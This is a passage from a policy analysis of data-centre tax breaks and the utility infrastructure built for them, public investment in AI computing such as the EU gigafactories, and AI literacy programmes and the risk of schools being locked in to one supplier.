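The exemption's defenders include construction firms and electricians, who depend on the building boom, as well as technology companies. One union told JLARC that its apprenticeship courses had grown from 300 people to 500 in a few years. Loudoun's taxpayers also have an interest in keeping the exemption. But it costs almost $2 billion a year, and some people want that money for schools or child care, so the exemption has begun to create political pressure against itself.

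### Forecasts in other states

Virginia is not the only state to have misjudged the cost. Bloomberg Government compared early figures with later ones in several states:

| State | Early figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | $130 million (forecast) | More than $1 billion in fiscal 2025 |
| Georgia | $10 million in 2020 | $625 million in 2025 |
| Illinois | $10 million | $370 million after four years |

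Good Jobs First, an American group that tracks subsidies to companies, has tried to add up the national cost of these tax breaks. Its April 2025 report, LeRoy and Tarczynska's *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control* (2025), found ten states that each gave up more than $100 million a year, or about $3.1 billion together, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Losses From Data Center Tax Breaks Top $3 Billion Annually* (2025).

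A year later, its research found that Georgia, Virginia and Texas were each losing at least $1 billion a year, while 14 states did not disclose their losses, News From The States reports. Georgia has since raised its forecast of losses for the 2026 fiscal year by 664 per cent, to $2.5 billion, according to AutoInformed's summary of the group's latest report.

Good Jobs First wants states to end these tax breaks, but its totals are not enough to decide whether they should. If an exemption attracted a data centre, abolishing it would not have brought in the full tax, because some of the servers would have gone elsewhere. But a state that publishes no figures cannot know whether its tax break is a no-regrets policy or an expensive mistake. Long agreements make the problem worse. Popular Information's *How data centers are blowing a hole in state budgets* describes one that Amazon signed in 2014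 and could last until 2055. Officials first expected it to cost $77 million, but the state could forgo 20 times as much.

By March 2026, more than a dozen states were curtailing or rewriting their laws on data-centre tax breaks. Minnesota repealed its sales-tax exemption for the electricity that data centres use, which the AI Now Institute's *Repeal or Limit Corporate Tax Exemptions* presents as an example for other states. Ohio's governor imposed a moratorium on exemptions. States can therefore withdraw these tax breaks, but most of these efforts concern future claims and leave open how states will treat companies that already have agreements.

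### When a power station outlives its customer

A legislature can stop exempting next year's servers from tax, but it can do much less about a power station that a utility has already built to supply data centres. Utilities normally recover the cost of a plant through customers' bills over its working life, which can easily be longer than the contract that justified building it.

Suppose a utility builds a $1 billion plant for one data centre and writes off the cost evenly over 30 years, or about $33 million a year. The data-centre company signs a 15-year contract, pays that amount each year and leaves when the contract ends. The utility still has $500 million to recover. If it cannot find another buyer for the power and spreads that sum equally across 500,000 households, each owes $1,000. Interest and the utility's profit, which this example leaves out, would add to the bill.

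Louisiana has accepted a mismatch of this kind. In August 2025 its Public Service Commission approved a plan by the utility Entergy to build three gas-fired plants for a Meta data centre. The plants cost about $3.2 billion and should run for 30 years or more, but Meta's contract lasts 15. On the same even schedule, about $1.6 billion of that cost would remain when the contract ended. Any extra payments in the contract would reduce that sum.

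Meta may renew, and Entergy could use the plants to replace older ones or supply other factories. In that case Louisiana's households would gain a modern power supply that Meta had half paid for. The commission was in effect betting that somebody would want the electricity in 2045. That may be a reasonable bet, but it isn't a no-regrets policy, because other customers lose if it fails.

Virginia faces the same risk on a larger scale. JLARC's consultants found that data centres were paying their full share of current electricity costs. They also forecast that, if unconstrained, the state's demand for power would double within ten years, mainly because of data centres. JLARC estimates that the new plants and lines, along with other effects, could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation. If the demand did not appear, or several large data centres closed,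 the remaining customers would have to pay for infrastructure they did not need.

Small suppliers are especially exposed to unpaid bills. Some data centres in Virginia buy power through electric co-operatives, which their customers own. If a large data centre refused to pay its bill, the other members would have to cover it, and JLARC warns that a big enough bill could bankrupt the co-operative.

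The power supply also makes the tax break harder to end. If Virginia let the exemption expire and the industry shrank, other customers would pay a larger share of the existing power system's costs. Households that gained nothing from the exemption would then have a reason to defend it. An analyst who judged the tax break and the power supply separately would miss this connection.

### Making the customer carry the risk

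Ohio has moved some of the risk back to the companies. In July 2025 its utilities commission approved a rule for new data centres above 25 megawatts in the utility AEP Ohio's service area. Each must pay for at least 85 per cent of the power it has contracted for, so a data centre that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 40 still pays for 85. The obligation lasts up to 12 years, including four in which the data centre can build up to full use. A company that cancels its project or cannot meet its obligations pays an exit fee.

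The rule discourages companies from reserving power they may never need. Developers often approach several utilities about a single project, which makes total demand look larger than it is. After the rule took effect, AEP Ohio's list of proposed data centres shrank from about 30,000 megawatts to 13,000. Some of the missing projects may have been real ones that moved to a cheaper state, but speculative requests probably account for much of the fall.

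Twelve years is still much shorter than the life of a power line. If a utility writes off a $120 million line evenly over 40 years, the line costs $3 million a year. A company that paid the 85 per cent minimum for 12 years and then left would have covered about $31 million of the $120 million. The rule protects other customers well if a project collapses early, but less well if the company leaves on schedule. It works best for lines that somebody else will use afterwards.

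Forecasts can also change within a year or two. PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, serves Virginia, much of Ohio and all or part of 11 other states. In January 2026 it lowered its forecast of demand for the next few years, partly because it had examined data-centre requests more strictly. It still expected rapid growth over the following decade, so the revision is poor evidence that the boom is ending. But it is a good reason for a utility not to commit 30 years of its customers' money on the basis of one year's forecast.

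### What happens if the power is not there

Building too little would also cause problems. JLARC expects that if Virginia's utilities fell behind, they would keep older fossil-fuel plants running longer and make new data centres wait for a connection. Scarce power would raise prices for everybody. Catching up would be slow. JLARC's consultants found that, even leaving aside the state's clean-energy law, meeting half the forecast demand would require a large new gas plant about every two years for 15 years.

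Grid planners have to start before they know how much of the demand is real, because a new line can take many years to approve and build. The regional upgrades that Pfeifenberger and colleagues recommend help because planners can build them in stages. A line into a growing region can also serve homes, factories and wind farms if the data centres never come, whereas a plant beside one isolated campus may have no other customer nearby.

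The companies that want power quickly also gain the most from getting it, which strengthens the case for making them pay. If a data centre will earn large profits from opening two years sooner, its owner can afford to promise payment for longer. An owner who refuses may doubt the company's own forecast. But overly strict rules, such as requiring a 30-year guarantee from every customer, might drive away projects that would have covered their costs.

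JLARC recommends that Virginia clarify that utilities may delay, but not refuse, service to a large new customer when the grid lacks capacity. A delay costs the data centre's owner money and postpones the taxes its county hoped to collect. But it also gives the utility more time to decide whether to build a new power plant, a decision it cannot reverse if it builds too early.

Voters may now cause some of the delay themselves. On 3 November 2026, local ballots in ten US states included 41 measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Most would restrict construction, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026),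 which lists utility bills, water use and air pollution among opponents' concerns.

People organise ballot measures where a project has already angered them, so these towns were not a random sample. The results still matter for planning power stations, because a forecast based on companies' requests can correctly reflect what they want and still be wrong if residents vote against the projects. If a utility has already built a plant to supply a data centre, a local vote that blocks the data centre may leave customers elsewhere paying for the plant.

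### Which parts earn the label

An open-ended tax exemption for every replacement server is not a no-regrets policy, even in the loose sense. Virginia's governments would be better off without the exemption if a quarter of the investment would have come anyway, and the state treasury loses money under either of JLARC's estimates. An exemption limited to the first set of servers comes closer to being no-regrets, because it costs less and the cost comes at the same time as the construction jobs. It still doesn't qualify if most companies would have built there anyway.

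Building a power station for one customer is not a no-regrets policy either if the contract is half as long as the plant's life. It may be a good investment, and regulators who approve it should defend it as one, with an estimate of who else might buy the power. A grid upgrade that other users will need soon anyway comes much closer to no-regrets, provided planners do not enlarge it for data centres that may never be built.

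Minimum payments and exit fees have a strong claim to be "no-regrets" for other electricity customers. If the expected demand is real, the data centre pays for power it was going to use anyway, and if it isn't, the company covers more of the loss. The main risk is that a good project goes elsewhere. Publishing the yearly cost of each tax break has the strongest claim. Virginia already collects the figures from companies, and the 14 states that disclose nothing could start doing the same without making promises to anyone.

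## Judging public investment in computing power

Governments buy computing power, or pay part of its cost, so that researchers, small companies and public bodies need not rely on a few large cloud providers, which rent out the use of their data centres. A single purchase can bind a government for several different lengths of time:

| Part | How long it binds | What makes it hard to change |
|---|---|---|
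| Chips | About three to six years | Old chips lose most of their resale value |
| Building and grid connection | Decades | An empty building is a reason to buy more chips |
| Software | As long as people use it | Programmers may have to adapt it to another maker's chips |
| Staff | Several years | Skilled operators are scarce and leave if funding stops |
| Annual budget | One year | Without it, the machines stand idle |

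The budget is harder to change than it looks because the running costs are large. At €80 per megawatt-hour, electricity for a site that drew 150 megawatts all year would cost about €105 million. A parliament could refuse to pay, but the chips would then lose value while idle.

### How long a chip stays useful

The EU's joint supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU, treats five years as the typical period for writing off AI computing equipment. In 2025 Amazon cut its estimate of the useful life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its estimate to five and a half. That November the investor Michael Burry argued that two or three years was more realistic, because Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, keeps releasing much better ones. Defenders of the longer estimates reply that older chips can move to less demanding work, such as answering users'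 questions with smaller models.

Part of this dispute is about what "useful" means. A chip may run for many years, but it is worth replacing once a newer one would make much better use of the same space and electricity. Suppose new chips do three times as much work per unit of electricity. A site that has used up its power supply can grow only by removing old chips, so it will replace them early, while a site with spare power can add new chips and keep the old ones for students' projects. An analyst should therefore ask about the site's power supply and users before accepting any estimate of a chip's useful life.

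### The spending that a €1 billion site implies

Suppose a government spends €1 billion on a site, with €600 million for chips that last five years and €400 million for a building that lasts twenty. Keeping the site current for the building's lifetime means buying chips three more times, which adds €1.8 billion if each set costs the same as the first. The first decision therefore implies €2.8 billion of spending, before electricity and staff.

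The total depends heavily on how long the chips last. If they last three years, the government needs seven sets and spends €4.6 billion, compared with three sets and €2.2 billion if they last seven.

The cost also depends on what the government means by keeping the site current. Suppose a euro buys four times as much computing power every five years. A government that only wanted to maintain its original capacity would spend about €197 million on the three later purchases, and about €1.2 billion in all. But researchers who study the largest AI models may need far more computing power with each purchase, and for them even €2.8 billion could be too little. Officials who propose a site should say which level of computing power they are promising.

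The government is free to stop after five years. If it writes off the building evenly, €300 million of the cost will remain, but that money is a sunk cost. However, the building makes it cheaper to carry on in the same place, because another set of chips would cost €600 million there, whereas a new site would cost €1 billion.

### Code that fits one maker's chips

In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that lets programmers use its graphics chips for general calculation. Researchers and companies have since built many tools on it. Programs written directly for CUDA do not run on other makers' chips unless somebody translates them. Many AI researchers now work in PyTorch, a free toolkit that hides much of the difference between chips, so ordinary projects can often move to another maker's chips with little effort. Code tuned closely to one chip is harder to move.

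Suppose 200 research groups use the €1 billion site, and each needs three months of a programmer's time, at €8,000 a month, to switch to another maker's chips. Switching would cost €4.8 million in total, less than 1 per cent of the price of a new set of chips. The groups would have good reason to object even to this relatively small sum, because they would pay it while the ministry collected any saving on the chips.

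Lost speed could cost much more. If the groups' programs ran 10 per cent slower on the new chips, the government would in effect lose €60 million of its €600 million purchase. AI systems that write code may reduce both costs, and officials can measure the reduction by testing real programs before ordering.

### Europe's gigafactories: private sites with a public customer

The EU plans up to seven AI "gigafactories". Each will eventually have at least the computing power of 75,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a model from 2022. *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity* puts the public contribution at up to €10 billion, half from the EU and half from national governments, and the expected private investment at €20 billion or more. Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that the EU has committed only about €1 billion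 so far.

Private consortia will finance and run the sites, paying for the buildings, electricity and staff. Under EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), governments will buy a guaranteed share of computing time for five years, starting when a site is ready to operate. The EU can contribute at most 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, and national governments must at least match its contribution. If AI demand collapses, the owners will bear most of the loss on the building, so governments could leave this scheme much more easily than the imaginary €1 billion site.

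The purchase also comes in two stages. The EU is legally committed only to the first, in which a medium-sized site installs the equivalent of at least 25,000 H100 chips and a large one at least 40,000. The second would add about €4 billion for expansion, but only if the EU provides for it in its budget for 2028 to 2034. By then officials will know more about demand, chip prices and how well the operators perform.

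Stopping after the first stage may be harder than the contract suggests. Bidders must plan for both stages, with financial projections that assume the second payment and locations that can support the full expansion. A medium-sized site could end up with land and power for three times as many chips as it holds. Its owners and the host country would then have a strong case for the remaining money, even though the EU never promised it.

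Governments also take a risk on price. The first-stage contract for a medium-sized site is worth at least €200 million, or €40 million a year if payments are even. Bidders must offer prices for the whole contract. If the market price of equivalent computing fell by 20 per cent a year, a government that bought each year's supply separately would pay about €134 million for the same amount, roughly €65 million less. If computing became scarce and prices rose, the fixed price would protect the government. Second-stage prices will follow an index that reflects inflation and chip improvements, which reduces the risk for later purchases.

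Governments could resell computing time they do not need, according to preliminary slides from June 2026 (EuroHPC JU, *AI Gigafactories Info session*). This would help if one country had bought too much, but it would help less if demand had fallen everywhere, because the resale price would have fallen too.

Consortia can buy hardware from any supplier in Europe or in countries the EU considers like-minded. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies. Evaluators compare chips by performance, so the rules do not favour one maker. But protection against lock-in to a supplier is only one item in a criterion worth 8 of the 100 technical points. Technical points make up 40 per cent of the overall quality score, so the whole criterion contributes at most 3.2 points out of 100.

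The contribution to Europe's economy and technological independence counts for more, up to 12 points, but it is different from the ability to switch suppliers. A site that replaced a sole American supplier with a sole European one would be less exposed to decisions in Washington but just as dependent on one company.

Consortia are also expected to have European-controlled software running within four years of opening. The first public contract pays for five years of use, so governments might get only one year of that software before the contract ends.

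At first, ready-made AI services, such as access to models that the operator hosts, will take up half of the computing time that governments buy at a medium-sized site and 40 per cent at a large one. These services suit a town council with no programmers, but they could be harder to leave than plain computing time, because the council's staff will adapt their work and records to a particular service. Governments can change the mix in later contracts.

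The scheme has already run late. On 22 October 2026, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had received no bids and had moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December. The lack of bids is weak evidence of poor demand, since companies often submit large bids in the last few days. On 5 November the organisers gave bidders for medium-sized sites until 4 February 2027, so that national governments could finish their budgets, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Later that month Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton announced a joint bid for a Nordic-Baltic site, according to Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026).

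### Britain, the United States and India

A single budget decision was enough to stop Britain's plan for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, which is the opposite problem from lock-in. In October 2023 the government chose the University of Edinburgh to host an £800 million machine. A new government shelved the project in August 2024, along with £500 million for other AI computing, saying that its predecessor had not set the money aside. In June 2025 it revived the project and promised up to £750 million.

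The university had already spent £31 million on a building for the machine. If the government had never revived the project, the building would have been a stranded asset. Instead, it was closer to an option, because it kept a suitable site available while ministers decided. The ten-month interruption still did harm, because researchers could not plan experiments around a machine that might not exist, and a university has little reason to train operators for a project that the next budget may cancel.

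Britain has also tried more than one chip maker. Isambard-AI, a £225 million machine that the University of Bristol opened in 2025, uses 5,448 Nvidia chips, while the smaller Dawn in Cambridge began with chips from Intel. Running both lets officials see how easily researchers' programs move between makers. But a second supplier protects a government only if it stays in the market, and Intel wound down that line of chips in 2024.

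The US National AI Research Resource is easier for a government to leave than either of these. In 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years, with a new round of equipment every two years. The National Science Foundation, which funds university research, began a much smaller pilot in January 2024. Researchers apply for time on existing government supercomputers or for computing that companies have donated. Nvidia pledged $30 million of support and Microsoft $20 million.

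The pilot lets the government start quickly and learn what researchers need before it builds anything. But donors can withdraw as easily as the government can. Free computing also encourages students to learn the donor's system and write their programs for it, so their laboratories may pay to keep using it when the credits run out. Spreading donated computing time across several companies' systems makes this less likely, provided researchers use more than one.

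India, a lower-middle-income country, subsidises chip rental. Its government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years for computing and other AI programmes. Private companies own the chips and rent them to approved users, and the government pays up to 40 per cent of the price. If demand disappears, the government can end the subsidy without having any machines to dispose of.

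Indian officials accept chips from several makers, but at least three quarters of the 18,693 chips that companies offered in the first round, announced in January 2025, were Nvidia's. Accepting other makers' chips had little immediate effect, probably because the companies bought what they expected customers to want. The policy still lets officials bring in competitors later without renegotiating the programme.

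### Independence from whom?

Supporters of public computing power want researchers and companies to be able to develop AI without needing permission from a few technology firms. The Commission says the gigafactories will let Europe develop advanced AI on its own infrastructure, under its own rules. Critics reply that governments will replace dependence on a cloud company with dependence on a chip maker. *AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure*, a Commission presentation (Ceccarelli, 2026), puts Europe's dependence on non-EU AI technology at about 100 per cent and warns of export controls and suppliers who set prices unilaterally.

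Dependence on a cloud company can cause harm faster than dependence on a chip maker. A cloud company can raise its prices at the next renewal or close an account within days. A chip maker has less power over machines it has already sold, although their owner still needs repairs and software updates. If a chip supplier cut Europe off, a site with new chips would probably have several years to find an alternative. Owning chips, or having them under European control, therefore gives Europe time to adapt, even if all of them are foreign.

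However, foreign governments can keep some influence over chips after they are sold. EuroHPC JU's June slides would require gigafactories with American chips to comply with any US restrictions on how the chips are used. The slides also bar consortia from moving chips elsewhere without the public buyers' agreement. That stops companies from diverting subsidised equipment, but it makes the chips harder to sell if a site fails.

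Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) argues that the customers large enough to make the gigafactories profitable are likely to include the American cloud companies whose dominance the programme is meant to reduce. The tender rules allow such companies to be major customers and exempt the services they sell from some of the conditions on European control. Each bid still needs a lead company under European control, and consortia must plan how to attract more European customers over time. In a letter, German AI associations had asked for stricter rules that would exclude any consortium in which cloud companies from outside Europe held a dominant position (KI Bundesverband, 2026).

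Open Future also objects that building very large sites ahead of demand steers European AI towards work that needs them. This is a form of path dependence. If computing time on huge machines is cheap and plentiful, researchers will choose projects that use it, and the machines will later seem to have been necessary. A shortage also steers research. Scientists who cannot get large amounts of computing time will study smaller models, and officials may wrongly conclude that these scientists never wanted to study larger ones.

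Better evidence could settle much of this disagreement. Officials could collect it from sites that already exist:

- **Switching tests.** How many hours of work, and how much speed, do typical users lose when they move to another maker's chips?
- **Customer shares.** How much of the capacity do the largest cloud companies use after three years, and is their share falling?
- **Supply interruptions.** How long could the site keep working without new parts, software updates or licences from its main supplier?
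- **Repeat prices.** Does the supplier charge an existing site more for its second set of chips than it charges a new customer?

If most programs can be moved to another supplier within weeks and a site could run for years without its current one, public ownership has given the government real independence. If programs can't be moved and the supplier charges existing customers more, the government has mostly changed which company it depends on. Results will vary between sites, so a successful test in Bristol would not show that a gigafactory in Spain would pass.

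### Renting, buying in stages and mixing hardware

Renting is the obvious smaller alternative to the €1 billion site. Suppose the same computing power costs €170 million a year to rent, excluding electricity and staff from both options. The table gives total spending in billions of euros at constant prices, assuming nobody will buy the empty building.

| Government stops after | Own the site | Rent |
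|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| 10 years | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 20 years | 2.8 | 3.4 |

Renting saves €150 million if the government stops after five years but costs €600 million more if it continues for twenty. The five-year saving disappears if the government could sell the building for €150 million, which is quite possible where power connections are scarce. Owning can also be better if no cloud company will take sensitive medical records on acceptable terms. A government that rents should avoid a long minimum term, which would remove the flexibility it is paying extra for.

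Staged purchases work best when officials buy the site and the chips separately. Land, planning permission and a grid connection can take years to obtain, while chips quickly become outdated, so a government can secure the site first and choose the chips shortly before it needs them. It should also design the building for more than one cooling system, because a hall that suits only today's chips may limit which ones can replace them. If it never buys the chips, it loses the cost of the site. The power supply needs a separate check, as it does for private data centres.

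The government could buy €200 million of chips in each of three years instead of €600 million at once. The later purchases would include newer models, and the government could cancel them if researchers did not use the first batch. But it would have less computing power at the start and might lose a bulk discount. Researchers who need the whole machine for a single large training run would have to wait until the third year.

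Buying some hardware from a second maker is insurance against lock-in. Suppose a government spends €120 million of its €600 million budget on a second maker's chips, and these do 15 per cent less useful work for the money. The lost work is worth €18 million. If competition then leads the main supplier to take 3 per cent off the next €600 million order, the saving covers that cost. The second maker's machine has to be large enough for serious work, or researchers will ignore it and nobody will learn how to switch.

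Short rentals for researchers who cannot otherwise do their work come closest to being no-regrets in the loose sense. The government gains experience immediately and loses a year or two of rent if demand fades. The gigafactories' first stage qualifies less well, because governments promise five years of payments before anyone has shown that public users will need the computing time. Buying the whole €1 billion site immediately relies on twenty years of demand. It could still be the right choice, but its backers should present it as a €2.8 billion decision and compare it with rental offers for the same work.

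## Judging AI literacy programmes

AI literacy programmes can create lock-in, even though teaching people about AI looks like the safest of these measures because it requires no construction and nobody has to undo a lesson. One programme can combine lessons in judging what an AI system produces, training on one company's product, free licences, a legal duty to train people, and certificates, and these differ greatly in how hard they are to change. A teacher can rewrite a lesson in an afternoon, but a school district whose teachers have built three years of courses around one chatbot might need months to leave it.

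### Lessons that outlast the product

The US Department of Labor has published a voluntary AI literacy framework for employers, schools and training providers. It covers how AI works, where people use it, how to instruct it, how to check its output and how to use it responsibly. Tips on wording instructions may date quickly as models change, but workers will need to check claims against trusted sources whether AI progress is slow or fast. The department calls the framework a starting point and promises regular updates, so nobody is tied to the current version.

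One hour of AI literacy lessons a week takes 38 hours from other subjects over a 38-week school year. A school can avoid most of that loss by teaching AI literacy in lessons it already gives, for example by asking a history class to find the errors in a chatbot-written essay.

It is harder to establish whether pupils learn the skill. Interface, a think tank, cites a 2024 review of AI literacy tests in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026). The review found that researchers had checked few of the tests beyond basic validity, and none across cultures.

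The LIFT AI Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Senate, might help in judging AI literacy programmes, depending largely on how much of its money goes to evaluation. It would let the National Science Foundation award grants to universities and nonprofits for school curricula, teacher training and ways to evaluate AI literacy, according to 404 Media's *OpenAI, Google, and Microsoft Back Bill to Fund ‘AI Literacy’ in Schools*. The three companies would gain if schools taught more pupils to use AI, but the bill's definition of literacy also includes interpreting AI output critically and reducing its risks. Grants like these are fairly easy to redirect because each one ends and the next applicant can propose something else.

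### Company money for teacher training

In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, the country's second-largest teachers' union, announced a national AI training programme funded partly by three AI companies. Gecker (2025) reports in *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training* that Microsoft is contributing $12.5 million over five years, OpenAI is providing $8 million in money and $2 million in technical resources, and Anthropic has offered $500,000. The union hopes to train 400,000 teachers in five years, about a tenth of all American teachers. The companies' contributions come to about $58 per teacher, enough for a workshop but not for a long course.

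The union's terms limit its dependence on any one company. Educators design and lead the sessions, the union owns the materials, and teachers try tools from several suppliers. At a three-hour session in San Antonio, about 50 teachers wrote lesson plans with ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and two products designed for schools. If Microsoft stopped paying, the union would lose more than half of the companies' contribution but keep the course. The National Education Association, the largest teachers' union, set similar terms for a $325,000 Microsoft grant. It aimed to use the grant to train at least 10,000 members in a school year.

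Such terms do less to control what a course leaves out. A company that pays for training has little reason to want a session on when not to use AI. The Next Web's *How Google, Microsoft and OpenAI came to shape what US children learn* reports that the journalist Natasha Singer watched Microsoft staff teach about 200 teachers to use Copilot the day before the federation's announcement, and that the session reminded her of drug companies' seminars for doctors. But the funding has evidently not stopped the federation's president, Randi Weingarten, from opposing a use that its donors would welcome, since in 2026 she called for elementary schools to hold off using AI with pupils.

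Whole countries have made deals with AI companies too. The table draws on Singer (2026), in *As Schools Embrace A.I. Tools, Skeptics Raise Concerns*.

| Country | Supplier | Planned reach | What people learn to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | OpenAI, through a local financial company | 165,000 educators | ChatGPT Edu, a version for schools and universities |
| United Arab Emirates | Microsoft | More than 200,000 students and educators | Microsoft's AI tools |
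| El Salvador | xAI, Elon Musk's AI company | More than a million students | A tutoring system that uses the chatbot Grok |
| Estonia | OpenAI and Google | Teachers and students nationwide | ChatGPT and Gemini, with their limits and risks |
| Iceland | Google and Anthropic | Several hundred teachers | Gemini or Claude |

Each of the first three deals offers one company's product to a very large group. The figures come from announcements in late 2025, so they show planned access rather than actual use. How difficult and expensive it is to leave will depend on the contract terms and on how much teachers build with the product.

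Estonia trained its teachers on two chatbots, which should make either one easier to give up. Researchers at the University of Tartu also worked with OpenAI to adapt ChatGPT for Estonian schools, so that it answers pupils with questions instead of solutions. This probably makes it a better teaching tool, but it could tie schools to OpenAI. If the researchers keep their own record of how the assistant should behave and how they tested it, Estonia could ask another supplier to build an equivalent.

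Iceland's programme comes closest to the small, reversible trial that both sides of the debate over adoption speed would accept. Only teachers use the chatbots for now, and the University of Iceland will study how they use them.

### How free accounts become hard to leave

In *Universities Need AI Infrastructure. They Don't Need AI Lock-In*, Smith (2026) describes how a university comes to depend on an AI supplier over several years. Staff build their routines around the product, create custom assistants in it, store knowledge there and connect other systems to it. Changing suppliers then means rebuilding all of this.

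An imaginary district that gives 1,000 teachers free accounts for three years would go through the same steps. In the first month, only the accounts tie it to the supplier. By the end of the first year, teachers have saved their work and built assistants that mark homework the way they would. In the second year, they write lesson plans that tell pupils exactly what to click. By the third, they use the product out of habit and teach new colleagues to do the same. Then the free period ends and the supplier sets a price. The table gives invented figures for the hours each teacher would need to move to a competitor.

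| What has built up | Training on one product | Training on several, with files that other products can read |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 1 | 1 |
| Stored work and custom assistants | 4 | 1 |
| Lesson plans | 15 | 5 |
| Habits | 10 | 3 |
| Total hours | 30 | 10 |

If an hour of a teacher's time is worth $40, switching suppliers costs $1,200 per teacher in the first case and $400 in the second. Under a three-year renewal, the supplier could therefore charge $400 more per teacher each year than an equally good competitor before switching was worthwhile. If the district had trained its teachers on several products, that margin would be about $133. Across the district, the difference is $800,000 over three years, although the accounts were free when the district chose how to train people. AI tools that convert lesson plans automatically could reduce these costs, and the district can test this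 by moving one school's plans.

Renewal prices have so far gone down. California State University (CSU) first signed with OpenAI in January 2025, without competitive bids. In the year to June 2026, it paid $15 million to offer ChatGPT Edu to 500,000 people, or $30 each. It now pays $13 million a year for up to 675,000 people, or about $19 each, according to LAist's *CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT*. UC Davis' *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms* announces a 40 per cent cut in the annual price for staff, from $240 to $144, but also new daily limits on use, which a university would miss if it compared only prices.

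Falling prices could reflect hard competition for customers, but a company might also charge little now because it hopes to profit from users' habits later. A couple of renewals are too few to tell which explanation is right. CSU can cancel each year if it gives notice, so the contract binds it much less than its three-year term suggests. Students may keep using the product for up to a year after they graduate, which could carry their habits into their first jobs.

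Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026) reports that the University of California, a separate system, agreed to a one-year deal with OpenAI from December 2026 for $1.2 million. This is a real example of the kind of one-year licence that the imaginary education ministry rejected. Faculty may decide whether to use AI in their courses, but their representatives complained that they learned of the final decision only an hour before the public did. Lecturers would do much of the work of switching, so they are the people to ask how hard it would be.

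UNSW Sydney bought 10,000 staff licences for ChatGPT Edu in 2025 (Templeton and Holman, 2025, *UNSW Sydney inks Australia’s biggest ChatGPT Edu deal with OpenAI*). A year later it extended the service to 80,000 students and staff. The university now pays for the amount of text the models process, within a fair-use limit, instead of for each licence (iTnews, *UNSW reveals new measures to deal with AI cheating*). Its bill should therefore fall if people use the service less.

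But Lagonsin (2026) reports in *OpenAI & UNSW Sydney launch ChatGPT Edu for 80,000* that the university is also building OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, into its courses. If UNSW changed supplier, lecturers would have to rewrite those courses, even if the models had processed little text. Smith sees more promise in UNSW's plan for a system that offers several companies' models. He wants universities to run the logins, data access and rules themselves, so that they can replace the underlying model.

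Education Week (2026) reports that Los Angeles schools paid $3 million for a chatbot from AllHere, a company that later filed for bankruptcy. Lesson plans that work with several products also protect schools when a supplier fails.

### School laptops and coding lessons

Technology companies have made large promises to schools before. Google promoted its cheap Chromebook laptops through its Gone Google campaign, and school handbooks in nine states included almost identical lines about how the laptops helped students reach their potential. Chromebooks made up 59 per cent of the mobile devices shipped to American schools in 2025, according to figures cited by The Next Web. American schools have spent tens of billions of dollars on classroom technology in a decade, and Singer concludes that laptops and learning apps have generally not improved results.

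The One Laptop per Child programme made a similar promise in poorer countries. Researchers who studied hundreds of schools in Peru found that it improved neither pupils' cognitive skills nor their academic results.

Disappointing results alone don't show that schools are locked in to Chromebooks. The 59 per cent includes both replacements and first purchases, so it can't separate schools that prefer Chromebooks from schools that would find it hard to leave them. In 2026 Los Angeles agreed to stop issuing Chromebooks and iPads to pupils from prekindergarten to first grade, which shows that a large district can reverse course after ten years. But these pupils need laptops least, and a high school with all of its homework online would find it much harder to stop issuing them. Schools probably wasted some money, and lock-in may exist in the older grades.

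The drive to teach every child to code began with a warning that there were too few engineers. In 2013 the nonprofit Code.org, with funding from Microsoft and Google, released a video starring Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg. Code.org later helped persuade dozens of states to pass laws promoting computer science. Software engineers now generate code with AI, and in 2026 Code.org renamed itself CodeAI.

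A pupil who learned to code may still have gained, since being able to read a program helps in checking what an AI system has written. If other lessons would have served pupils better, the loss was hard to foresee in 2013, so in Liebowitz and Margolis's terms it was bad luck rather than an avoidable mistake. The movement changed its name quickly, which suggests that it was not locked in to coding. It kept its place in schools and its access to lawmakers, and used both for the next subject. That is closer to entrenchment, and it matters for AI literacy because companies are now offering to pay for that too. Even if a ministry can rewrite a syllabus within a year, it could still rely on the same few companies to write the next one.

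### What learners gain

*AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026), by EdReports, an American nonprofit that reviews teaching materials, examined what ten suppliers said publicly about their AI products. Only one cited outside evidence about how its AI tool affected students' results. Two named an independent evaluator for their AI features, but one of these evaluations covered bias and transparency. Some suppliers advertised the new AI version of a product on the same page as research done before the AI was added.

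EdReports' finding shows how little a district can learn before it buys. It does not show that AI features fail to help, because EdReports chose the ten to represent different kinds of company and did not test any products. Independent help is also scarce. Common Sense Media, which had rated more than 2,800 educational products for their learning potential, paused those reviews in January 2026 to focus on the risks of AI products.

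Students' opinions are mixed. More than 94,000 people answered a CSU survey in autumn 2025, according to NPR's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026). About 64 per cent of the students said AI had helped their learning and 35 per cent said it had harmed it, while 65 per cent doubted that it benefits education overall. Students can easily feel that a chatbot has helped them and still remember less afterwards, so these answers cannot replace test results.

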